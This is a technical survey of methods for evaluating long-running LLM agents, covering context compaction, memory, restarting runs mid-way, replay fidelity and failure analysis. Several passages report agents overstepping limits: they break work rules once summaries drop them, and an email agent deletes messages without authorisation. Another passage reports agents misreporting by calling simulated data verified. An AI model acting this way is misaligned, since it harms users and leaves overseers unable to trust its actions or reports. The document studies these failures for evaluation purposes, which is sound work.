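The files usually don't show the rules an agent was given about how to work. In the program-rebuilding tasks, there were three of these rules: no copying the original program, no using the internet, and writing an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, although the harness explicitly prompted for lasting constraints.

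Salle and colleagues attribute the rise in omitted rules to agents summarizing earlier summaries, since a rule lost from one summary can't be recovered in the next. That must be part of the explanation, but the models also differ greatly. Over all its compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted only 0.51. If the models that compact most often also omit the most rules, the average will rise with the number of compactions even if no single model gets worse, just as a pooled hazard can fall even if the hazard doesn't fall for any individual task. The omissions also can't explain why agents began to break the rules, because the violations began before the first compaction.

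In *Lost in Context Compaction*, by contrast, violations appeared only after compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from an inbox but not to act until told. They compacted its context at 100,000 tokens, then sent a message that prompted it to continue but did not authorise any deletion.

| Condition | Sessions with unauthorised deletions |
|---|---|
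| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

The first comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compaction, because the message to continue came only after compaction and may have prompted some deletions by itself. The last two conditions used the same summaries and the same mailbox, so the drop from 30 violations to 13 is better evidence that the missing instruction mattered. The agent also deleted emails more often when the summary had lost the instruction (28 of 75 sessions) than when the summary had kept it (2 of 25). However, memory loss alone doesn't explain the violations, since 13 occurred while the instruction was visible to the agent.

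Estimates of how often instructions survive compaction vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long histories and found that 17% survived on average, while Salle and colleagues examined 269 constraints from real programming sessions and found that 81% survived. Neither figure is a general survival rate, because the studies tested different kinds of instructions under different conditions. Many of the real constraints described features of the product, and summaries omitted only 6% of these, compared with more than a third of instructions about how to work or what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues also tested weaker summarisers and placed most instructions among unrelated material.

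A practical remedy is to store constraints separately and add them to the context after every compaction. When Wang and colleagues did this, over 90% of the constraints survived.

### Effects on when agents stop

Compaction can make an agent stop later as well as earlier. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, compaction was associated with fewer early exits on the longest tasks among agents prone to giving up, but also with an 8-point loss of accuracy on short tasks. GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem of running too long. On one set of tasks, 42% of its runs with compaction reached 100 or more tool calls, and none did without it. Agents often rechecked values that were still in their memory.

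A model that can choose when to compact may do so long before it has to. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) also calls this context anxiety, although it differs from finishing the task early. Without an instruction to wait, Kimi first compacted when its context was a median of 29% full, and Claude Opus at 16%. When told to wait until the context was 85% full, Kimi first compacted at a median of 84%. One sentence in the prompt can therefore change how many resets a run contains.

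### Memory between attempts

An agent that tries a task six times will often solve it at least once without learning from earlier attempts. To find out whether memory helps, evaluators have to compare it with plain retries, and *VRL-Bench* is built around that comparison.

After a failed attempt, a memory method may use the task, the environment's public rules, the record of earlier failures, and the number of attempts left. It may also keep text the agent wrote during those failures. It gets no other observations, and the model's parameters stay the same. In the comparison condition, no text from earlier failures reaches the next attempt. All methods share the same first attempt, so luck at the start can't favour one of them. Each case ends at the first success or after six attempts.

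The benchmark tested three existing methods: Reflexion, which has the agent write a reflection on each failure, and adapted versions of Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE, which maintain a set of notes. On 100 simulated shopping tasks, these percentages succeeded within six attempts:

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4 nano | GLM-4.7-FlashX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without memory | 45 | 39 | 50 |
| Reflexion | 51 | 55 | 46 |
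| Dynamic Cheatsheet (adapted) | 46 | 45 | 39 |
| ACE (adapted) | 59 | 50 | 45 |

Every method helped two of the models and hurt the third. Some of the differences are within the margin of error, but GPT-5.4 nano's 16-point gain with Reflexion and GLM's 11-point loss with Dynamic Cheatsheet are not.

A further experiment varied how often the agent saw its reflections. On 134 household tasks, the agent solved 76.1% when it always saw them, 74.6% when it never did (plain retries), and 81.3% when the harness withheld them at random a quarter of the time. These figures have wide margins of error. With constant reflection, the agent solved 15 tasks that it missed with plain retries, but it also missed 13 that it had solved with plain retries. A wrong diagnosis of the first failure can evidently keep the agent from an approach it would otherwise have found by chance.

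Memory also changes what scores for repeated attempts measure. The rate of success within six attempts estimates pass@6 if the retries are independent, but if the agent keeps memory between attempts, it measures how often the whole six-attempt procedure succeeds.

### Memory between sessions

*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tests memory using tasks that an agent normally can't complete without it. Each of 60 cases has three programming sessions on the same code. The first two contain information the agent couldn't guess, such as an arbitrary marker that a reviewer wants in all future exports. The third requires that information without stating it, and hidden tests check the result. Singh ran every case three times under each condition, using GPT-5.5.

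| Memory available in the third session | Passes out of 180 |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Plain summaries of earlier sessions | 21 |
| Retrieved records of earlier sessions | 21 |
| Written reflections | 67 |
| Exact text of the key event | 89 |
| Exact text plus organised notes | 95 |

Plain summaries were no better than no memory. Organised notes added little to the exact text, and the difference between 89 and 95 could easily be due to chance. The design favours exact storage, because most cases depend on reproducing a particular string, and a summary such as "the reviewer wants a marker" is useless without the marker. Summaries may do better when a later task needs only the gist.

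The totals probably understate how much memory matters in these cases, because they include two categories that didn't need it. Without memory, the agent passed all 18 runs in those two categories but only 3 of the 162 runs in the others.

The third session starts from the code the earlier sessions left, faulty or not. Memory could therefore have affected the result partly by changing the code in the second session. To isolate memory's effect on the third session, an evaluator would have to start that session from the same code in every condition.

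Small differences in set-up may also have large effects. An agent using Mem0, a commercial memory service, set to store text exactly, passed 20 of 180 runs in the original study and 97 of 180 in Singh's follow-up. The agent without memory passed 21 in both studies, so a general change in task difficulty is unlikely to explain the increase.

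## Restarting an agent from the middle of a run

An evaluator can fix the starting state in the middle of a run as well as between sessions. For example, she can save the agent's context and environment at step 100 and let the agent continue from there many times. This is a repeated-run design. Doing it at several steps of one run also makes it a tracking design, because it shows how the agent's chance of success changed as it worked.

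### How much of the outcome is already settled

The prefix value V(h) is the probability that an agent succeeds if it resumes from history h with its remaining budget. V starts at the agent's success rate p on the task and ends at 1 if the run succeeds or 0 if it fails.

Suppose p is 0.5. Counting success as 1 and failure as 0, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p) = 0.25. At any step t, this total splits into two parts:

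$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(V) + E[V(1-V)]$$

Var(V) is the part settled by step t, because some runs have reached better positions than others. E[V(1 − V)] is the part still open, the average uncertainty about how a run will end from its current state. If half of the runs reach a state with V = 0.9 and half reach one with V = 0.1, every run is 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, so the settled part is 0.4² = 0.16. The open part is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in either state.

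| Point in the run | V across runs | Settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 in every run | 0 | 0.25 |
| Step t | 0.9 in half, 0.1 in half | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| End | 1 in half, 0 in half | 0.25 | 0 |

Fresh runs alone can't show whether an agent's outcome is decided early or late in a run. One agent might succeed whenever it picks the right database in its first step and fail whenever it picks the wrong one. Another might work faultlessly until the end and then guess between two answers. If each succeeds half of the time, both have a pass@1 of 0.5 and a pass^2 of 0.25.

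An evaluator can estimate the split with one extra continuation per run, since the rest of the original run already counts as one, provided she picks the runs at random and not because they failed. Two continuations from the same state both succeed with probability E[V²], and two fresh runs both succeed with probability p². The difference is Var(V), which in the example is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16.

Continuations from one state share everything that happened before it, so their outcomes are correlated. In the example, the correlation is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, so ten continuations from each of ten runs would estimate p only about as precisely as 15 fresh runs.

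V can also show where a single run went wrong. According to *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026), the changes in V over a run add up exactly to the outcome minus the initial expectation. A failed run on a task with p = 0.5 loses 0.5 in total, whether at one step or over fifty. Each change combines the effect of the agent's action with the effect of what the tool returned, so a drop in V may call for better planning, better tools or both.

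An agent's next action may explain little of the remaining variation in its results. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) ran game-playing agents several times from the same state. The first action after the restart accounted for only 3.1% of the variance in results for a strong agent, compared with 40.5% for a weaker one. The strong agent usually chose the same first action in every continuation, so nearly all of the variation came from what happened afterwards.

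### Measuring prefix values in real failures

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how V changed during failed programming runs. They first ran an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 100 steps. The agent succeeded in 68% of the 1,200 runs. It solved 77 tasks in all eight runs and 28 in none. The published counts give an intraclass correlation of about 0.75, so differences between tasks, which were fixed before the agent's first step, accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation in outcomes.

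Shen and colleagues used failed runs only from the 21 tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of its eight attempts, because tasks at either extreme are of little use for finding where a run goes wrong. If the agent never solves a task, V is near zero from the start and no step can lower it much. If it almost always succeeds, there are few failures to study.

To rebuild an intermediate state, the researchers started a fresh container and ran the agent's recorded commands in order. After each command, they compared its output and the changed files with the record, ignoring differences such as timestamps and temporary paths. If anything else differed, they dropped the run and looked for a replacement. Of the 94 runs they tried to replay, 70 matched throughout. Most of the others printed something unpredictable, such as a random token.

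They ended up with 47 failed runs. In each continuation, the agent received the recorded messages up to the chosen step, with nothing added, and worked on with the steps it had left. The benchmark's own tests then graded the result. Since many continuations from every step would have been too expensive, the researchers concentrated them where V seemed to change:

1. They ran eight continuations from each of a series of checkpoints, every 5 steps up to step 50 and every 10 steps after that.
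2. Where the success rate fell by at least 25 percentage points between neighbouring checkpoints, they tested the midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half had the larger drop, and so on until they reached two consecutive steps. They did this for up to three drops per run.
3. They raised the number of continuations on both sides of the largest drop to 32.
4. They looked for the point of no return, starting from the first checkpoint at which every continuation had failed.

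The certified point of no return is the earliest step at which the evaluator can say, with 95% confidence, that the agent's chance of success (V) is less than 15%. If all 24 continuations from a step fail, the upper limit on V is about 10%, so the step qualifies. One success in 24 would raise the limit above 15%. The name is a little too strong, since a run past this point could still have a one-in-ten chance of success.

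All 47 runs had such a point, but in two of them it was step 0, before the agent had done anything. Each of these two tasks had qualified because two of its eight original runs succeeded. When the researchers ran the agent eight more times on each task, it failed every time. The original successes were probably lucky, and the agent's true success rate on these tasks was too low for a failure to be informative.

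### Sudden and gradual loss

Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if at least half of the total loss in V happens at one step, and an erosion otherwise. They found 17 cliffs and 30 erosions.

One cliff occurred in a task about the spacing of figures in a plotting library. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from step 5. At step 6 it decided that the problem was in a different part of the code and searched for the relevant files, and it succeeded in none of the 32 continuations from there. The search itself did no damage. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes this kind of step, which has almost no direct effect but a large total effect because it changes what the agent chooses later. In a typical erosion, by contrast, an agent working on a symbolic-algebra library succeeded in 6 of 8 continuations from step 5, and its chances of success fell gradually over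 about twenty steps as it pursued a wrong theory.

The largest drop usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. Agents apparently went wrong on these tasks while still reading and forming a diagnosis.

This seems to conflict with *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which examined how closely agents kept to a standard path of tool calls. It found no clear gap in adherence at 10%, 25% or 50% of the way through a run, and concluded that agents drift gradually instead of taking one wrong turn early. But an agent can adopt a wrong diagnosis without making an unusual tool call. In Shen and colleagues' data, 81% of the decisive steps only read something, compared with 75% of all steps. Comparing tool calls could easily miss a loss that would show up in a prefix value.

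The exact location of a drop is uncertain. When Shen and colleagues simulated their sampling procedure on the fitted curves, the procedure picked the correct decisive step only 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. The point of no return is more dependable because finding it means testing whether V is low, not comparing several noisy drops.

Some late drops also occur because the agent has too few steps left. A continuation from step 80 has only 20 steps, and 31% of all continuations ran out. When the researchers repeated the first round of sampling for ten runs with the full 100 steps available, the largest drop moved to a later step in four of them. Limiting continuations to the remaining steps is right for deciding whether to restart, but it can make a slow agent appear to have made a mistake.

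### Judges' labels and measured drops

Researchers usually locate failures by having a person or a model read the run and label its first mistake. Shen and colleagues had four OpenAI models each read the 47 failed runs. The models labelled a mistake 162 times and found none 26 times. The agent's measured chance of success did not drop at 107 of the 162 labelled steps (66%). Only 7 labels fell in the interval with the largest drop, and 43 came after the point of no return.

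The judges also disagreed with one another. GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer for only 21 of 57 runs, including ten successful runs used as a control. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra agreed on 52, but both found a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs. A human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5, who labelled a smaller set, marked mistakes in successful runs less often, but V did not drop at 5 of the human's 10 tested labels or at 9 of Claude's 12.

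The 66% figure probably includes some real drops that the sampling missed. Most labels had only 16 continuations on each side. If the true chance of success fell from 50% to 40%, a test of that size would show no drop about a third of the time. If a label came after the run could no longer recover, V was already low and could not fall much further.

A more fundamental problem is that a drop in V measures how much worse a step was than what the same agent usually does from that point. Suppose an agent misreads a date format in 95% of runs, always fails when it does, and otherwise always succeeds. V is 0.05 just before the misreading and 0 just after. A judge who labelled the misreading as the cause of every failure would be right, but the measurement would show almost no loss at that step.

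Finding habitual mistakes like this requires changing the step as well as resuming from it. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by whether acting on it changes the outcome of a replay. That test would reward the judge in the date example, because correcting the format would make the run succeed. But *ReplayRCA* acknowledges that an intervention can work without addressing the earliest cause, as when an agent repairs a file that an earlier error had damaged.

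### What restarting gains

Prefix values can also tell a controller when to abandon a run. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the first step at which a fresh run, using only the remaining steps, would have a chance of success at least 10 points higher than continuing. They then calculated how often the agent would succeed under different rules:

| When to restart | Success on the 47 failed runs | Success on all runs of these tasks |
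|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 44% |
| At the measured restart point | 29% | 57% |
| At the point of no return | 20% | 53% |
| At GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 32% | 40% |
| At o3's label | 12% | 41% |
| Always at step 10 | 37% | 37% |

Restarting at the measured point raises expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting based on the judges' labels lowers it. But the calculation assumes that a controller using prefix values never restarts a run that would have succeeded. The researchers had to assume this because they measured those values only in failed runs. For the judges, they accounted for restarts of successful runs, based on how often each judge flagged one.

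On the failed runs alone, GPT-6.1 Sol's labels did slightly better than the measured restart points. They did worse overall because they would have interrupted so many successful runs. The comparison therefore shows how valuable it is to recognise a failing run, but not that a controller could recognise one from prefix values. Testing that would require measuring V in successful runs too. These data also can't provide Var(V), because estimating it requires a random sample of runs and V was measured only in failed ones.

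Shen and colleagues also carried out 240 real restarts, eight for each of the 30 failed runs that had a restart point. The restarts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. But for 13 of the 30 runs, the restart point was step 0, where restarting and continuing are the same. Calculations from the published results give success rates of 26% for restarting and 27% for continuing in those 13 cases, and 49% and 25% in the other 17. Restarting seems to help considerably once a run has gone wrong, although choosing steps where V happened to look low probably exaggerates the difference.

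Results for the judges were similar with a second agent, based on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, where 63% of the labelled steps showed no drop. Restarting at the measured point gained only 5 percentage points, because this agent solved 34% of its original runs and often ran out of steps. Both agents used models from the same family and ran in the same harness on the same benchmark, so the results may not carry over to other agents.

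The method also requires many continuations, about 331 for each of the first agent's curves. Of these, 55 served only to test the judges' labels. *Divergent Paths* (2026) proposes a method that takes less compute, in which a model learns to estimate a run's chance of success from its history and a few finished runs of the same task.

### A learned estimate of how far continuations differ

Recursive Semantic Divergence, the measure proposed by Abichandani and colleagues, concerns what continuations do and ignores whether they succeed. For a state s, it is

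$$U(s) = E\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, d(a_k, a'_k)\right]$$

where a and a′ are the actions in two independent continuations from s. The distance d is 0 if the two actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 if the relationship is unclear. GPT-4.1 made these judgements. The factor γ, set to 0.8, gives later steps less weight. If two continuations contradict each other at the first step, have an unclear relationship at the second and agree from then on, their total is 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4.

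A low value of U limits how much the agent's next action can vary. If U is 0.1, two continuations contradict each other at the first step at most 10% of the time, and at least 80% of the agent's possible next actions, weighted by probability, are equivalent. These bounds hold for the true value of U and assume that equivalence is judged correctly.

Measuring U directly would require pairs of continuations from every state of interest. Abichandani and colleagues instead collected complete runs of the same task and compared the actions at the same step number. They trained a small network to predict future disagreement. Its training target combined the measured disagreement over the next three steps with the network's own estimate of the disagreement after that. Once trained, the network scores a state from its text without any new runs.

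The shortcut has a drawback because, once two runs diverge, step 10 of one has a different history from step 10 of the other. The network therefore has to estimate how continuations from a single mid-run state would differ, and the researchers do not report testing these estimates against such continuations.

U and V can also give very different impressions of the same agent. Suppose one continuation books a hotel and then a flight, and the other books the flight first. The measure counts two contradictions, for a total of 1.8, even though both customers get the same trip. It gives a score of 0 to an agent that always fails in exactly the same way.

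Abichandani and colleagues used the measure as a reward for training agents to be more consistent. They tested four Qwen models on two benchmarks, ToolSandbox and τ²-bench, and calculated how much the agents' progress varied between runs by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. This ratio fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was for Qwen-2.5-3B on ToolSandbox, from 0.90 to 0.44.

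The exception was Qwen-2.5-7B on τ²-bench, where the ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.89. On one task, training made the agent fail more often, so its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125, while the standard deviation fell by less. In the other cases, the drop in the ratio can overstate the gain in consistency. Average progress rose in all eight combinations, which lowers the ratio even if the scatter stays the same.

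Comparing actions directly is more informative, and the results were mixed. For the 7B model, disagreement between runs fell by 53% on ToolSandbox but stayed the same on τ²-bench. The model's pass@1 on ToolSandbox also fell, from 29.7% to 25.0%, so greater consistency didn't lead to more completed tasks. The Qwen-2.5 models were tested on only eight tasks per benchmark, so small differences in these scores mean little.

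### When a resumed run is still the same run

A prefix value is misleading if the restored state differs from the original in a way that affects success. *Belayer* (2026) divides an environment's state into files, running software and external systems, and restores the files and running software together with the context from the same step. *SPROUT* (2026) bans background processes, so that saving the disk is enough. *RippleCP* (2026) saves files and the conversation but not running processes. It also can't control the model's randomness, so it repeats comparisons whose results are unstable.

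Restored copies of a run can agree with one another and still differ from the original, so checking them only against one another isn't sufficient. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with a fixed script in place of a model, in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They restored copies of 24 states from identical snapshots. The copies of each state always behaved like one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring that too made every copy match the original. Comparing only final scores would have missed the problem, because they were the same in every case.

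Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish repeating exactly the same events from producing events with the same probabilities. An evaluator investigating one incident may need exact repetition, but estimating a prefix value requires new events with the same probabilities. If the harness restored the generator to the same position before each of 32 continuations, they could all meet the same tool failures, and the evaluator would mistake the effect of those particular failures for the agent's average chance of success.

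Hidden state can matter even when everything the evaluator checks is the same. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. With the recorded settings, 42 runs matched in their printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. Most of the 26 extra mismatches under the recorded settings differed only in the printed expiry of login tokens, and ignoring the printed output narrowed the gap to 4 runs.

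But one run passed every check under both methods despite a hidden difference. Repeated logins had produced the same token when the generator was reset each time, and different tokens when it wasn't. Liu and Lu then had both versions log out with the current token and try to edit a playlist with the first one. The edit worked in the version with different tokens and failed in the other. An agent continuing from these two apparently identical states could therefore succeed in one and fail in the other.

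Replaying recorded responses avoids some of these problems. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) guarantees that its method reconstructs the logical steps of a run if the set-up is fixed, the software is deterministic given its inputs, and the record contains every outside response and is checked during replay. Replay works only up to the point where the agent resumes. As *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out, a list of stored responses is no use once the agent makes a different request.

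A model may not repeat its earlier actions when a run is replayed, so *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) proposes reporting how often the replayed actions match instead of claiming an exact copy. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), a connection error interrupted one simulation, and a replay with the same seeds differed from the part already completed. The researchers kept the entire replay as a new run, because joining its ending to the original beginning would have produced a sequence of events that had not occurred in any run.

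A clean replay of a past incident doesn't prove that a safeguard worked. OpenAI tested new safeguards by replaying situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, and cautions that the model might not repeat the same action because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. If a model repeats its misbehaviour in 40% of replays, five replays would all be clean 8% of the time even if the safeguards did nothing. To tell whether the safeguards work, an evaluator has to replay the situation many times both with and without them.

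## What to record and how to analyse it

An evaluator can resume or replay a run only if the harness saved enough of it. Comparing runs also requires information that final scores leave out, such as when each run started and why it stopped. The harness should therefore record each run as a whole, every step, and anything still unfinished after the run.

### The record of runs and steps

| Recorded once per run | Question it answers |
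|---|---|
| Task and its version | Which runs are repeats of the same task? |
| Fingerprint of the starting state | Did those runs start from the same state? |
| Versions of the model and harness, including prompts, tools and memory | Was it the same agent each time? |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | How much could the model's output vary? |
| Budget of steps, tokens or time | Did the agent run out of room? |
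| Batch, start time and number of parallel runs | Could an outage or a busy server have affected several runs at once? |
| Stop reason | Did the agent finish, use up its budget or get interrupted? |

A fingerprint is a short code computed from the state of the environment, such as the contents of its files and databases. Different fingerprints show that two states differ, but a match shows only that the parts included in the calculation are the same. The record should therefore list those parts.

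| Recorded at every step | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The exact context the model received | Could the model still see the rule, or its own earlier error? |
| The action, with all its arguments | What did the agent do differently from other runs? |
| The full observation | Did the agent have evidence that something was wrong? |
| Fingerprint of the environment | When did a run and its replay begin to differ? |
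| Any compaction, with the text before and after it | Did a summary lose or change something? |
| Retries, delays and tool errors | Did the infrastructure cause the problem? |

A log of the conversation can differ from the context the model received. After a compaction, the log may still contain an instruction that is no longer in the model's context. Someone reading the log would conclude that the agent ignored the instruction, when in fact the harness had removed it.

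To record the context at every step, the harness can save only what was added since the previous step, plus a full copy whenever it removes or rewrites part of the context. This takes much less storage than saving every context in full, because each one mostly repeats the last. If the context grows by 200 tokens per step, 500 full copies contain about 25 million tokens, while the additions total 100,000.

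Shen and colleagues built the fingerprints for their replay checks from the list of changed files, the command's return code and git's report of code changes. They finalised their 26 rules for ignoring harmless differences in output before the first agent run, so they could not adjust the rules later to keep convenient replays.

*Harness or Model?* (2026) shows why these details matter. It tested whether a lower limit on the length of tool outputs would make a coding agent cheaper to run. But the test ran on a different day from the main runs, with 8 parallel runs instead of 12 and one attempt per task instead of two. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the test ruled out the output limit as an explanation for the agent's costs, but the current version calls the test inconclusive. The harness also saved only previews of the outputs, so no one can work out how much text the lower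 limit would have removed.

### Effects that outlast the run

Casheekar and Tangirala propose an open-effects record for operations and resources that may still matter after a run stops. The evaluator adds an entry whenever an action starts something that may stay active, change later or reach another run. Here are its nine fields, filled in for the earlier example of a refund that the payment system processes overnight:

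| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and task | Run 12, refund task |
| Initiating event | Step 31, refund requested for order 5521 at 17:02 |
| Resource and controller | The refund, controlled by the payment system |
| Observation handle | The refund number, which the evaluator can look up |
| Effect status | Pending |
| Possible transition | Paid or rejected by 06:00 |
| Cross-run scope | Any run that uses the same customer account |
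| Verification | Payment system checked at 17:05 |
| Analysis disposition | Unresolved |

The evaluator uses the possible transition to help judge whether the score is final, and the cross-run scope to help judge whether the runs are separate. If she finds the next morning that the customer has the money, she changes the status to success and the disposition to closed.

Status and disposition are separate fields because an evaluator's decision about how to analyse the runs doesn't change what happens to the refund. If she counts two runs that share an account as one unit, the refund is still pending.

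The software around the tools can fill in many of these fields automatically, and the agent can add entries through its own reports. An empty record doesn't prove that nothing is left over, because the software and the agent may both have missed an effect.

### Tracing 95 failed runs

For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run, Claude filled in 38 fields, including where the fault entered, what evidence contradicted it and how the agents responded. Most of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection of failures on question-answering tasks.

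In the Who&When runs, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through. But many of these runs were short. The median run in the larger of the two groups had nine steps, so 18% of the way through is about the second step.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68, an agent received the evidence but either never mentioned it or acknowledged it and carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

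The sample contains only failures, so these figures don't show that agents usually ignore contrary evidence. Suppose 1,000 runs contain such evidence and the agents use it to recover in 900 of them. A study of the 100 failures would still find that hardly any agent acted on the evidence. Estimating how often agents use contrary evidence requires annotating successful runs too.

The annotations are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues have no measure of agreement between Claude and human annotators working from the same instructions. They did compare where Claude located the earliest fault with existing human labels for the decisive mistake, and the two were within one step in 59% of 88 runs. This is a loose check, since the earliest fault and the decisive mistake can be different steps.

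### Failures caused by the harness

The log search by Wang and colleagues, which didn't involve Claude, had traced 26 of one system's 58 failed runs (45%) to content-filter crashes, nearly all of which ended with an answer written by the harness. Crashes like these make an agent's failure rate ambiguous. Suppose the 58 failures had come from 100 runs:

| Treatment of the 26 crashed runs | Failure rate |
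|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 58% |
| Leave them out | 43% (32 of 74) |
| Assume all would have succeeded | 32% |

Leaving out the crashed runs gives the right answer only if they would otherwise have failed as often as the rest. That is doubtful, because a content filter reacts to what the agents write, and some runs may already have been going wrong before they crashed. If the claim is about the agent without the filter, the evaluator should report 32% and 58% as lower and upper bounds on the failure rate. If the claim is about the whole service, all 58 failures count.

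The stop reason also matters for estimating when agents fail. Suppose 50 of 100 runs succeed at step 20, and 25 of the remaining 50 fail at step 40. A Kaplan–Meier estimate that treats the successful runs as unobserved after step 20 gives a 50% chance of failing by step 40. But only 25% of all runs failed, and the successful ones can no longer fail. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting cumulative incidence, the share of all runs that have failed by each step.

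### Asking questions on a discarded copy

A probe is a question the evaluator asks at many points in a run, for example whether the agent may delete files outside the project folder. If the rule stays the same throughout, the answer should too. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) uses questions such as whether the last action succeeded, with all the possible answers listed. A simulator, a database or existing labels supply the right answers, so scoring doesn't depend on an AI judge.

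Asking the agent questions during a run can change what it does next. A question about deleting files may remind it of a rule it was about to overlook. Serval's reminders had this kind of effect in the ledger experiment. Questions also take up context and may reveal to the agent that someone is testing it.

The evaluator can avoid these effects by asking the agent questions in a copy of the context and then discarding the copy, as Ding and colleagues did. If the agent can use tools while answering, the evaluator also has to copy the environment.

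*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) asks each question on a separate copy of the same history, so one question can't influence the answer to another. It records replies in the wrong format as missing instead of guessing what the agent meant. An evaluator who does this should report how many answers are missing in each part of the run, because if an agent stops following the format whenever it is confused, the remaining answers will make it look more reliable than it is.

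If the evaluator can't copy the agent's state, for example when testing a commercial service, she can probe a random half of the runs and compare their success rate with that of the other half.

The evaluator should check the agent's actions against the rule as well as its answers, because an agent can answer correctly and still not act on its answer. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, agents rarely stopped searching even when they judged their own evidence to be useless. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* also points out that when a wrong action follows a wrong answer, the answer may not have caused the action.

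### A model of tasks, runs, position and earlier errors

An error at step 300 may have several causes, and a statistical model can estimate their effects together. Let p be the probability that the agent makes a new error at step t of run j on task i. A simple model is

$$\ln\frac{p_{ijt}}{1-p_{ijt}} = \alpha + u_i + v_{ij} + f(t) + \gamma\, e_{ijt}$$

The left side is the log odds of an error, which keeps p between 0 and 1. On the right, α sets the general error rate, u is the difficulty of the task, v is extra risk that lasts for the whole run, and f(t) is the effect of position. The variable e is 1 if an earlier error is visible in the context and 0 otherwise, so γ measures self-conditioning. If α is −4 and the other terms are 0, the agent makes an error at 1.8% of steps. With γ = 1, the rate rises to 4.7% once an error is visible.

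In the refund example, agent P's mistakes depend on the run (v), while agent Q's depend on the step's position (f). Separating u from v requires at least two runs per task, and separating v from f and γ requires many steps per run. Steps at different positions must also be equally hard on average, or the model must include another term for their difficulty.

Leaving out the task term can be badly misleading. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates will rank a failed run as riskier than a successful one 90% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either task, it does no better than chance because it gives every run the same rating.

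The same thing happens with whole benchmarks. In the data examined, over 99.93% of the pairs compared different tasks or different models. A predictor based only on difficulty scored 94.5% overall but 50% within tasks. Real monitors scored only 50–55% within tasks early in a run and improved later.

For this model, the evaluator also has to count new errors separately from inherited ones. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) analysed a 64-step calculation in which later steps used earlier results. The agent got 45 steps wrong. At 19 it lacked information it needed, and at the other 26 it only carried an earlier error forward. If the evaluator counts all 45 as new errors, γ will look large even if the agent never becomes more careless.

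*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted a larger model of this kind to 29,923 benchmark results, with terms for benchmark, task, model and harness. Each result covers a whole run, so such data can't be used to estimate the effect of position within the run or of earlier errors. When the outcome is a score instead of a pass or fail, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) separates whether the agent made a genuine attempt from how well it scored if it did. Without this separation, a few runs with no genuine attempt can account for most of the variation between runs.

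### Runs that were bad from the start

Errors can appear to cause more errors when some runs are worse than others. Suppose an agent misunderstands the task at the start of half its runs. It makes errors at 20% of steps in those runs and 2% in the others, and no error affects any later step. When all runs are pooled, the error rate is 18% after an error and 10% after a correct step, because most steps that follow an error come from runs where the agent misunderstood the task.

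The run term v can correct for this only if the extra risk stays constant throughout the run. *Capable but Unreliable* found that after a call outside the usual set of tools for a task, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. The analysis allowed each run its own average rate of such calls, but that doesn't correct for a temporary rise. If one part of a task takes five calls to an unusual tool, those calls will follow one another even if none of them causes the next.

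Wang and colleagues think this result supports a causal claim because it holds the model and task fixed. That seems too strong, since conditions within a run can still change. *Capable but Unreliable* itself acknowledges that a hidden feature of a run could affect both the agent's tool choices and its success, and proposes an experiment with branched runs.

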